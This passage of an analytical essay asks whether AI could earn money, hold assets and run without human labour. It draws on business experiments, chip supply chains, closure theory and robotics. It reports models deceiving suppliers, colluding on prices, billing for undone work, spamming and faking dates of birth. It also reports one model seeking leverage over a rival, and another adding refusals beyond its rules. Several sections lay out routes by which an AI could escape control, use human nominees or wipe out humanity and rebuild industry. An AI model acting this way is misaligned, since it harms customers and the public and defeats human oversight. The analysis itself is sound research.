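The lowest figure is the size of one very large company's workforce, so the copies would not outnumber humans. But it understates the work they could do, since a copy that never slept would work more than four times the hours of a full-time employee. It also leaves out any computers the developer uses to serve its customers. On inputs like these, Karnofsky's argument depends less on the initial number of copies than on how he expects that number to grow. He expects the copies to earn money and spend it on hardware to run more copies, while some of them look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware. He thinks the result could be a "virtual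 economy" at least as big as the human one.

Karnofsky's comparison may overstate how much the copies would earn. He compares them to unusually well-paid people, such as software engineers and traders who use mathematical models, who earn a lot partly because they are scarce. If millions of copies offered the same service, its price would fall, and if they all traded on the same opportunity, they would soon use it up. The copies might still produce a great deal, but much of the benefit would go to their customers.

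In the scenario that Karnofsky considers most likely, companies run the AIs because they are profitable, and the companies keep the profits. The AIs would need to divert some of that money or find people willing to hold property for them. He thinks the situation might be more dangerous if people restricted human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computers, because a single AI that escaped would find plenty of hardware to rent and few competitors for it.

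### What AI-run businesses have earned

Several companies have tested whether AI can make money on its own. In 2025 Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Claude lost money, had an identity crisis and let employees talk it into selling them tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. In a second phase, with more capable models and better tools, Anthropic largely eliminated the loss-making weeks and added machines in New York and London. These shops had an unusually friendly market because they were set up for Anthropic's own staff. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that *Wall Street Journal* reporters, by contrast, manipulated a similar machine into giving away its entire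 stock, which bankrupted it.

Simulations make it easier to compare models. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The model has to find suppliers, bargain with them by email, set prices and handle refund demands. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and reliable ones can go out of business. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515. Progress has been fast. xAI's Grok 4.3 finished with $35, and Grok 4.7, released later the same year, finished with $10,537. But Andon Labs once estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000, so even the leader earned about a quarter of that.

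Newer models do not always score higher. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model recognised the test and remembered details from the paper describing it. It suspected a trap when a supplier closed down, and it treated customer complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

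Results with real customers have been much worse. On 30 November 2026 Andon Labs launched fifteen businesses, five for each of three leading models, and gave each business $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. The models chose their own business ideas, but they could not send unsolicited sales messages and had to deliver within 24 hours. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a loss for all fifteen. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the totals by model.

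| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it did the least. It spent little on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and asked for human help 21 times, which the rules did not allow. It also turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model to make steady sales, mostly of energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, but it spent more on advertising than its sales brought in. About 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. Andon Labs concluded that frontier models cannot yet run a profitable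 business alone but are getting close. Three days is a short time to judge a new business, and many human founders would also have been losing money at that point.

Looser rules have not produced better results. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Another, on Grok 4.5, had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Almost all the agents chose to stay idle for most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours without a break. In Bottleneck Labs' earlier experiment, *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent took over a working phone app for a day. It improved the code and gained five users but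 earned no revenue, and it spent much of its time looking for a way to reach customers.

The agents in these experiments can make a product and set up a website, but they struggle to find strangers who will buy from them. All twelve sales in the fifteen-business test came from people who had clicked on a Google advertisement. An AI that does tasks for an existing company avoids this problem, because the company brings the customers. On Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, which tests models on the core research tasks of a financial analyst, Claude Fable 5.2 led in November 2026 with 69 per cent accuracy, at a cost of $4.83 per task. That error rate might be too high for a human analyst, but at that price an employer could afford to have someone check the answers. The test doesn't measure whether a client would pay for the work, so it is only indirect evidence about earnings, but it suggests that AI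 is further along as a cheap worker for somebody else than as a business owner.

An independent AI would also have to pay for its own computing. The results for the fifteen businesses don't include this cost. In the seven-agent experiment, computing accounted for about $2,800 of the nearly $3,200 lost, or roughly $130 per agent per day. Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses took in about $44 a day each, before any expenses. The two experiments used different models and set-ups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an agent of this kind could not yet cover its computing costs. Cheaper computing could change that even if the agent got no better at running a business.

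### Employees, suppliers and rivals

AI can already get people to work for it, at least when a company backs it. *World's first AI store manager* (2026) describes Luna, an agent that received $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco, bargain with suppliers and hire staff. In August 2026 Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had to be reminded of its own policy on lateness. A month after the dismissal, a visiting journalist found the shop empty and losing money.

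There is less evidence that AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. In the shop experiments, it was mostly customers who persuaded the AI, talking it into giving away stock. The models do deceive their simulated suppliers. Andon Labs caught Claude Opus 5.5 multiplying the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presenting the results as its previous distributor's prices. In another run it invented a current supplier's prices, and the new supplier matched them. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose, which rules out slips of memory. But these are ordinary bargaining tricks, and a simulated supplier may be easier to fool than a real one, who can call someone to check.

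One model went beyond tricks and sought leverage over a competitor. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes Claude Fable 5's plan to turn him into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The prompt makes the final bank balance the only measure of success, so the plan served the goal the model had been given. It is still a small example of the process Karnofsky describes, in which an AI seeks control over others because control is profitable.

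Simulations of competing models also bear on Karnofsky's assumption that AIs would work together. When several models ran machines at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games. But the agreements were fragile. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. So AI models can collude at other people's expense, but they cheat on their agreements much as human cartels do, and the next version of a model may stop colluding. Karnofsky's AIs would have to keep a far more dangerous agreement for much longer. One reader on the forum objected that even a tiny difference in goals might end the cooperation between powerful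 AIs. The reply was that nobody can be sure, but that developers may well build the AIs by very similar methods, which could give them similar goals.

### What an AI can own

Legally, an AI system is property, so it cannot own anything. Whatever it earns belongs to a person or company, usually its operator. The experiments all worked this way. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) explains that Andon Labs signed the lease for a café in Stockholm before putting an agent called Mona in charge. Even routine paperwork is designed for humans. When sign-up forms required a date of birth, Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to, calling it a false statement about identity.

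An AI could earn money without having an identifiable owner. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated newsletter that collects subscriptions and pays its own bills. If the record of its owner disappeared, the program would keep running as before. The economist Tyler Cowen has raised a related case, in which one AI agent creates another without instructions from anyone. He suggests nobody would own the new agent. It could take payments and buy its own server time, and since nobody would pay tax on its income, it could undercut competitors who did.

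Fagan thinks old rules of property law can deal with this. Under the doctrine of accession, a person can own something because of its connection to property they already own, so an AI on a server that only one firm uses would belong to that firm. If an untraceable AI is running on a cloud provider's machines, he would give it to the first party to access it and take custody, much as the law treats abandoned goods. If nobody would find that worth the effort, the government could offer a bounty. These are proposals rather than current court practice. If courts adopted them, people would have a financial incentive to capture a runaway AI with a large fortune. But the rule works only if someone can gain access to the AI, and an AI capable of amassing a fortune might also be good at keeping people out.

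Some legal scholars have looked for a way to put software in control of a company. Fagan cites a 2014 article by Shawn Bayern on the "zero-member LLC", a limited liability company with no human members, which a program could run under the company's own rules. Bayern also argued that a bank account doesn't need a named holder to function, since anyone who knows the passcode can use it. These arguments concern what the law could allow. In practice, banks have to know who their customers are, and authorities would probably not tolerate a memberless company once it became important.

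An AI could easily avoid most of these obstacles by using a human nominee. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent servers and buy property in their own names. The records name only humans, so the authorities may notice nothing unusual. As long as the nominee cooperates, the AI controls the assets and doesn't need to own them. But a nominee could keep the money, knowing the AI could not sue him, or go to the police. The AI would have to keep every nominee satisfied or afraid, which gets harder as the number of nominees grows.

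### Whether money would bring power

Money gives its owner power only while other people honour it. A bank balance is an entry in a bank's records, and the bank will freeze it if a court or government orders it to. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and Russia could do little to get the money back, despite having an army and nuclear weapons. An AI with a fortune and no army would be in a weaker position. A deed to a data centre is likewise worth little if the police do not enforce it and the power company cuts off the supply.

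The seven-agent experiment shows the strength and limits of this kind of control. When the Qwen agent sent too many emails, its service providers blocked the emails without needing to know the agent's goals. The agent then switched to sending invoices through a payment company. Bottleneck Labs voided all the invoices immediately, which was easy because it was watching and knew which accounts were the agent's. Freezing an AI's assets requires someone to notice the AI, trace the assets and be willing to act. Nominees make it harder to notice the AI and trace its assets.

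Success in business could make people less willing to act against an AI. If an AI earned its money by being useful, its customers, employees and investors, and perhaps a government that taxed it, would have reason to protect it because they would lose something if it stopped. They wouldn't have to like the AI or know its goals. Karnofsky expects that an AI base with enough allies and enough destructive power could make people hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Butler had made much the same point about steam power.

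This is a strong reply to the idea that people would freeze the accounts, but these protectors would defend the service, not the particular AI that provides it. Most customers would accept another model that could do the same work. At present another model usually can, and GPT-6 Sol's results suggest that it may do the job almost as well for much less money. A single AI in a competitive market therefore gains little leverage from being useful. It would gain far more if it had no close rivals, or if its rivals were working with it, because customers would then have nothing to switch to. Karnofsky's argument depends at least as much on his assumption that the AIs would cooperate as on the number of copies.

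## What keeps AI hardware running, and who does the work

An AI with money and loyal customers would still need people to keep its machines working. A model stops as soon as its electricity does, but if quartz mining stopped, chips already in service would keep running and the effects would take years to appear. The table gives how soon the effects would appear if everyone at one stage stopped work at once while people elsewhere carried on. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates, since nobody has tried this.

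| Work that stops | What goes wrong | When running AI suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Operating power plants and the grid | Supply and demand drift apart, or fuel runs out | Hours to weeks |
| Maintaining cooling systems | Pumps fail, filters clog, coolant leaks | Days to months |
| Replacing failed parts in data centres | Broken machines pile up and capacity shrinks | Weeks to years |
| Making chips | Nothing replaces the chips that wear out | Years |
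| Servicing chip-making equipment and supplying its chemicals | Factories stop within days or months, and chips then run short | Years |
| Mining and transport | Fuel runs short first, then materials and parts | Weeks to years |

### Power, cooling and repairs

OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that, if current growth continues, the largest training runs in 2030 will need between 4 and 16 gigawatts, enough for millions of American homes. Grid operators have to balance supply and demand every second. Software already does much of this, and people deal with what it can't fix, such as a tree across a power line. A data centre that loses grid power switches to batteries, which last minutes, and then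 to diesel generators, which often have fuel for a day or two before someone has to bring more by tanker.

Guesses about how long the grid would last if everyone vanished range from days to months. Hydroelectric and nuclear plants can run for a long time with little attention. But a nuclear plant normally shuts itself down if it loses its connection to the grid, and storms would bring down power lines with nobody to repair them. Some areas might still keep power long after most of the grid had failed, which might be enough for an AI that had chosen its location with this in mind.

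Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and if the cooling stops, they slow down or switch off within minutes. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) reports that cooling requires millions of gallons of water a day and that two-thirds of new American data centres since 2022 are in regions short of water. The power plants that supply data centres use far more water than the data centres do, so a water shortage can also disrupt an AI's electricity supply.

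Repairs are less urgent because software can move work away from a broken machine, so a data centre without technicians would lose capacity gradually. Building a new one takes far more labour. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene needs a few thousand construction workers for about two years. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that shortages of skilled workers could delay such projects. In its high-growth case, the United States would have to expand its apprenticeship programmes by at least half by 2030. For now, the growth of AI is increasing the number of people it depends on.

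AI chips last about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. At that rate, an AI company has to replace roughly a sixth of its chips every year to keep the same number running. But companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, so chips may be able to run for much longer than companies use them. An AI that could not buy new chips would have good reason to maintain its old ones.

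### Chip factories and their suppliers

*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. A new factory typically takes three to five years to build. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars and says the factories need specialised know-how that is hard to replicate.

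Some of the tightest constraints on AI chip production come after a factory has made the processor. A finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the growth of AI-generated video, reports that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90 per cent of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of the output of advanced processors. If processors ran short, factories could in principle divert some from phones and other products. Almost no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging is left to divert, and new plants take years to build.

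Chip factories depend on other firms for equipment and materials. dnhkng's blog post on the physical limits of AI, *silicon leash*, collects figures on these suppliers, mostly second-hand. The Dutch company ASML spent 17 years and more than €6 billion developing its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. A chip factory uses 2 to 10 million gallons of ultrapure water a day and hundreds of speciality chemicals from dozens of countries. Before 2022, Ukraine supplied about half the world's chip-grade neon. Russia's invasion interrupted that supply, but chip factories kept running because they had stocks and found other suppliers. The supply chain can therefore survive losing a major supplier, but only if somebody finds a substitute.

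An online atlas by Globaia maps the chain from raw materials to AI services. It shows 109 stages in 15 countries, with 213 dependencies between them. At 32 of the stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

People could stop an AI fastest by interrupting the parts of the supply chain closest to the running model, but this would also be the least targeted approach. Cutting the electricity would stop a model within hours, but the local hospital might lose power too. Withholding new chips would harm other people less, but the existing chips would run for years, and a capable AI could use that time to look for another supply.

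### Closure

The stages of the chain also depend on each other. Power stations need chips, chip factories need power, and both need trucks, which need chips and fuel. So a list of stages is not enough to tell whether machines could keep the whole chain running. Engineers who study self-copying machines use the term "closure" for the degree to which a production system makes or obtains everything it needs to maintain and copy itself.

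NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) traces the theory of self-copying machines to the mathematician John von Neumann, who imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts. Following instructions on a memory tape, the machine picks up parts, puts back the wrong ones and joins the right ones together until it has built a duplicate of its own body. It then copies the tape into the duplicate and switches it on. The tape needs to describe only the body, because the machine can copy the tape without interpreting it. This resolves an old objection that a self-copying machine would have to contain a complete description of itself, including a description of the description, and so on forever.

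Von Neumann's machine is supplied with fairly complicated parts, but a factory on the Moon would have to make its parts from lunar soil. In the summer of 1980, a NASA team studied whether such a factory could build copies of itself. The team designed one that would start from a 100-ton "seed", roughly the cargo of four Apollo missions. Robots would dig up soil and melt some of it into slabs for the factory floor. The factory would extract useful elements from the rest, shape them into parts and assemble the parts into machines under a canopy of solar cells. After a year of setting up, it would produce 100 tons of its own components a year. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who reported on the work, called the figures crude estimates.

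They break closure down into matter, energy and information. A system has matter closure if it can handle materials in every way its own construction requires, energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right form, and information closure if it can direct the whole process. A lunar factory controlled remotely by workers on Earth could have matter and energy closure but not information closure. AI today is closer to the opposite case, since it can supply a growing share of the planning and design while people supply nearly all the matter and energy. Ajeya Cotra's imagined workers with cameras and earpieces would be the extreme version, in which AI would provide all the information and people would do only the physical work.

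Filling one gap in closure usually opens others, because a machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own. According to Freitas and Zachary, the list of parts a factory must make stops growing only if each part adds, on average, fewer than one new part to it. Otherwise the list grows forever and closure is impossible. A list of 1,000 parts would grow to 2,000 if each part added half a new one on average, and to 10,000 if each added nine-tenths. Chip-making equipment pushes the average up, because it needs many parts that hardly anything else uses.

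Studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that factories could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure in particular uses that did not involve copying themselves. Engineers call the parts a factory can't make for itself "vitamin parts". These are light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Even at 95 per cent closure, a growing factory depends heavily on outside supplies. If the 100-ton factory doubled in size every year, it would need 5 tons from outside to add 100 tons in the first year, and 10 tons to add 200 in the second.

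| Year | Mass at start of year (tons) | Outside supply needed that year (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 80 |
| 10 | 51,200 | 2,560 |
| 20 | 52 million | 2.6 million |

The supply has to double every year along with the factory. If suppliers sent only 5 tons a year, the factory could never add more than 100 tons a year, and eventually it would need all 5 tons to replace worn parts. Leaving wear aside, a stockpile of 1,000 tons of vitamin parts would last between seven and eight years of doubling, and 10,000 tons would last only a little over three years longer.

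Measuring closure by weight also hides which parts are missing. Chips make up a tiny fraction of the weight of a data centre and its power supply. An automated economy that made everything except chips might reach well above 95 per cent closure by weight, but the AI running it still could not replace the hardware it ran on. Planners tend to leave chips until last. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, summarises a plan for lunar industry that would not make all its electronics locally until the sixth generation of equipment.

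Full closure is possible, because the world economy has it. Freitas and Zachary note that the machines we make include the ones that make all our other machines. But people run the world economy, and nobody designed it to be small. Freitas and Zachary wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown. If the minimum is small, an AI could become independent by building a much simpler economy, without automating the world's industry.

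### The self-destruction argument

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, compared defeat by a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that the AI would lose too, which is in line with Cotra's reasoning about extermination. If an AI killed everyone today, the grid would fail because nobody would be left to repair it. Even if the power stayed on, the chips would wear out, with nobody to make more.

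AI Impacts accepts that an AI might be clever enough to work out how to do everything itself, but argues that it could not be confident of succeeding until it had tried. Most people's hands are physically capable of the work in a chip factory, but few people could do it. Practising first would reduce the risk to the AI, but people would probably notice an AI making chips more easily than one hiding its motives. The AI could also keep the necessary workers alive and persuade or force them to help, but it would need experts in many countries, whose cooperation is much harder to get than that of a chosen few.

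The self-destruction argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals, but AI Impacts points out that the usual case for expecting it to seize power assumes this too. Even so, some human killers choose to die with their victims. A misaligned AI might also be desperate. If it expected its developers to replace it next week, it might prefer a small chance of surviving in an empty world to no chance. The argument is strongest for an AI that would lose little by waiting.

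*one does not simply replace the humans* argues that people are the best physical workforce an AI could have, because they will maintain its machines for money or out of conviction. On this view, even an AI that eventually wanted to do without people would gain by cooperating with them in the meantime. One commenter replied that the AI would then wait until it was self-sufficient, in which case its dependence on people would only delay the danger.

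### Rebuilding from scrap

One reader complained that AI Impacts had made no effort to see the problem from the AI's side and had overlooked obvious partial solutions. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes has tried to see it from that side, and he believes that the kind of AI he expects could wipe out humanity and rebuild industry after very little preparation. He imagines that everyone has died and that one AI, about as clever as von Neumann, is running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and solar panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also repair one another and build more robots from scavenged parts. There are chips in houses on every street, and hundreds of millions more in data centres.

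A critic answered that generators would break down within weeks or months and the grid would collapse within days, so the AI would run out of power long before it could make a chip. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel for this reason. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but he thinks a resourceful engineer could work around this with car batteries and ordinary parts. The critic had missed the solar assumption and agreed that, with solar power, an AI could rebuild its supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

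The power supply is therefore a problem only for an AI that needs a lot of power. A home solar array with a peak output of 5 kilowatts averages a little under 1 kilowatt over day and night, enough for one or two gaming chips. A typical server with eight AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so it would need a dozen such arrays and many batteries. Byrnes expects human-level AI to run on a single gaming chip, but he means a future kind of AI that works like the brain. He doesn't think today's language models will reach human level. The critic expected the first AI with such abilities to need much more computing power, and an AI that needed a whole data centre could not run on rooftop panels.

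Chip life matters less. Byrnes says that solar cells can work for thirty years and that chips reportedly last for decades, much longer than AI Impacts estimates. But even if one in six chips failed every year, as the shorter estimate suggests, an AI that had collected 100 million would still have about 16 million after ten years and 400,000 after thirty. If one chip could run one copy, that would be a large technical workforce with three decades to learn how to make chips. If each copy needed a hundred chips, only 4,000 copies would remain after thirty years, and the outcome would be much less certain.

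Byrnes also thinks the AI could make chips much more simply than people do, because companies have shaped today's supply chain to keep costs low rather than to keep it simple. The most advanced factories use ASML's machines, which project a whole circuit pattern onto the silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Electron-beam lithography instead draws the pattern with a narrow beam. It can draw finer detail, and Byrnes considers the machines vastly easier to build, but they are so slow that chip makers do not use them for mass production. He suggests that an AI with no competitors and plenty of time could fill square kilometres of warehouses with millions of these machines.

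This would replace one of the hardest steps in making a chip, but there are hundreds of others. The AI would still need very pure silicon, specialised gases, equipment for etching and coating, and parts for millions of electron-beam machines. *The Closing Window* considers it unlikely that anyone will soon be able to make AI chips without huge factories, because the process is among the most complex in existence. That is only indirect evidence against Byrnes, whose factories would be bigger than today's and would not have to make a profit. They might not have to produce very good chips either, if the AI could tolerate thinking more slowly. His proposal is a reason to doubt that the minimum machine economy is as complicated as ours, but it does not show how much simpler it could be.

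Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, divided the problem into 21 technologies, from self-repair and spare parts to energy supply and the upkeep of chip factories. He then asked several chatbots how hard each would be to achieve. Most of the answers implied that AI would need many decades, and in some cases more than a century, to master them without human help. Self-replication and resource acquisition were rated among the hardest. But in one run, Google's Gemini rated the technologies easier to develop without people than with them. Yamakawa warns against relying heavily on the ratings. They are weak evidence against Byrnes, or against Cotra's forecast of self-sufficiency within ten years, but the list shows how many different abilities AI would need.

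### How many people AI needs

In her discussion with Timothy B. Lee, Cotra proposes measuring AI's dependence on humans by counting the people needed to sustain the current AI population. She asks how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and calls for a detailed map of the people, machines and power plants that keep them running. She guesses that AI now needs tens of millions of people. She would like to track that number as it shrinks, because an AI that needed only a few thousand people could rely on volunteers or people forced to help.

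The guess is very loose. Lee agreed with it, but he had also suggested tens of millions for a future in which AI ran everything and machines did most of the physical work. Both figures can be right only if automation barely changes the total, or if they refer to different groups of people.

It is difficult to decide which workers to count because, as the interviewer Clara Collier remarked, the industries that support AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. An engineer who repairs power lines serves homes and schools as well as data centres. AI also depends on the farmers who feed her, and counting everyone who supports it this indirectly would include most of the workforce. A stricter count would include only the people whose absence would affect AI before anyone could replace them.

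The answer also depends on how long the AI has to last. Over a day, it might need only grid operators, technicians and some drivers. Over ten years, it would also need chip makers, their suppliers, miners, and people to train successors for all of these workers. A useful map would therefore count the workers needed for each of several lengths of time. Globaia's atlas could be a starting point, since it shows the stages and how they depend on one another. However, it maps sites and does not count the people who work at them.

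A good count of the people AI depends on would show how much of today's AI would stop if they withdrew their labour, and so how strong their bargaining position is. But it would not show whether a small remnant of AI could survive without anyone and slowly rebuild, as Byrnes expects. Even if AI needs tens of millions of people to run at its present scale, a few robots and some solar panels might be enough to keep a remnant running without them.

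## Whether robots can replace the people AI depends on

Most of the work AI still needs from people is physical. Robots would have to do all of it before AI could manage without people, and Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon they will. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and has written that it might exist within five. Lee puts the chance below 10 per cent within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

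Lee reasons from machines he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's robots delivering lunch on a university campus. They worked so well that he wrote they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but that still hasn't happened. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects a mixture of reliability, maintenance and thin profit margins. He draws a similar lesson from the driverless taxi company Waymo. Ten years ago its software handled about 99 per cent of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent. Even after someone builds a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take ten to twenty years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

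Cotra expects AI to learn physical work in the way it learned coding, conversation and essay writing. Developers had automated arithmetic and chess with specialised programs, but AI gained these later skills at about the same time, from training on a very broad range of material. She expects large increases in AI's general intelligence to help it do the same with physical work.

### Brains or bodies

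Cotra asked Lee whether today's humanoid robots are of little use because of their hardware or their software. She thinks software is the more likely cause. If she is right, a software update could let existing robots do much harder work. If the problem is hardware, better AI won't be enough until robots have better hands.

Lee thinks the robot hands on sale today are nowhere near as good as human ones, which have many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. In the debate, the interviewer Clara Collier summarised a more basic objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that robots lack the sensors to record what human touch detects, so developers don't have the data to train them. There is no record of touch comparable to the centuries of writing that language models learned from. Collier also gave the usual reply, that robots could make up for poor touch with other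 sensors, as self-driving cars supplement their cameras with radar and lidar. Some researchers are trying to collect the missing data. Clark describes a glove called Tactus that records what the wearer's hand feels and how it moves.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that hardware is not the bottleneck. Binder notes that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remote control for underwater construction and surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. These examples show that a machine can do skilled work without a human-like hand, provided something intelligent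 controls it. They are weaker evidence of how much skilled work it can do, or how fast. A split-hook wearer also feels the pull of the cable and usually has a good hand on the other arm.

One way to separate the two explanations is to have a person operate the robot by remote control. If the person succeeds where the software fails, the body was good enough. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a general-purpose robot model that folded laundry with a robot for which it had no laundry-folding data. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it folded T-shirts successfully 80 per cent of the time, about as often as experienced human operators who were trying the task on that robot for the first time. Since the software matched the operators on this task, the remaining failures could come from the arms, the controls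 or the lack of practice.

Google DeepMind released its Gemini Robotics 2 model in July 2026. The model's results depended heavily on the task. The figures come from Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* and eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*.

| Task | Type of hand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Five fingers | 92% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | Five fingers | 44% |
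| Handling a ziplock bag | Five fingers | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Five fingers | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | Five fingers | 32% |
| Inserting a part precisely | Two-fingered gripper | 89.6% |
| Picking up and placing objects | Two-fingered gripper | 74.2% |

Screwing in a bulb is harder than unscrewing one, eesel AI explains, because the hand must keep the bulb aligned while turning it. The same hand was used for both tasks, so it had the strength and reach, but it may have lacked the sense of touch needed to feel the thread catch. The simple gripper mostly did better than the elaborate hand, although on different tasks. That fits Binder's view that simple hardware can do a lot. It also fits Cotra's view, because a hand with 22 separate movements is much harder to control than a gripper that only opens and closes.

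Google DeepMind released the next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November. *刚被判“死刑”的具身模型，被谷歌救了？*, a Chinese news report (易, 2026), gives some of the gains over the earlier baseline. Success at picking up pastries with tongs rose from 5 to 100 per cent, at closing a toolbox from 0 to 93 per cent, and at untying a bow from 0 to 70 per cent. Hands do not improve that much in a few months, so the software probably accounts for most of the gains. These are some of the most dramatic examples, and across whole categories of task, success rates rose by 30 to 100 per cent relative to their earlier level. An improvement of that size would raise a success rate of 36 per cent to between 47 and 72 per cent, which is still too low for unsupervised work.

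General-purpose AI models are also learning to control robots. 易 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 64.9 per cent on the 42 simulated tasks of a test called RoboDojo Sim, ahead of most models built specifically for robots. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 per cent. Claude also got real robots to unscrew bottle caps and solve a Rubik's cube, in some cases without training on the task. This supports Binder's claim that an AI able to do any remote job could also operate a robot. But adjusting a grip many times a second as a cup slips is harder than working out how to grasp the cup, and Google still uses a separate model for those adjustments. In June, Anthropic found that its models had trouble getting a robot dog to move a beach ball precisely, and said that language models were far from solving robotics.

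So the recent evidence supports Cotra's view of what has held robots back until now. It doesn't settle how much better software could make robots with today's robotic hands, because nobody has yet run out of software improvements to try.

### Unfamiliar jobs

Much of the work that keeps AI running is more varied than factory work, where a robot can do the same thing all day. A robot that repairs power lines, for example, may never face the same fault twice.

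Robots cope fairly well with small changes. *WLA³* (2026) tested a robot model on six tasks it had already practised, after moving the objects and changing the lighting and background. The model succeeded 81.9 per cent of the time. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that general-purpose robot models are usually more sensitive to the camera's position and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background. This is a problem for repair work, where the robot has to stand wherever there is room.

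New tasks are harder, though sometimes a robot mainly needs better instructions. π0.7 at first succeeded with an air fryer only 5 per cent of the time. After its developers spent half an hour rewording the instructions, it succeeded 95 per cent of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can figure out tasks*. It couldn't make toast when simply asked to, but it could when someone talked it through the steps. This limitation matters less to the argument than it seems to, because a capable AI could give those instructions. Google has an early version of this, which pairs a model that plans with one that moves the robot's arms.

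Robots in real workplaces have failed in stranger ways. In November 2026 the Chinese company AgiBot had six humanoids work for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) relays a newsletter's account of the shift. The robots handled 1,730 tasks, and four of the six robots finished the shift. One could not stock shelves. Another could not get round a full rubbish bin and walked out of the shop.

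### Wear and repair

Lee also objects that humanoids are not durable. A human body, with the right inputs, can work for decades and heal its own cuts. He contrasts this with a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days.

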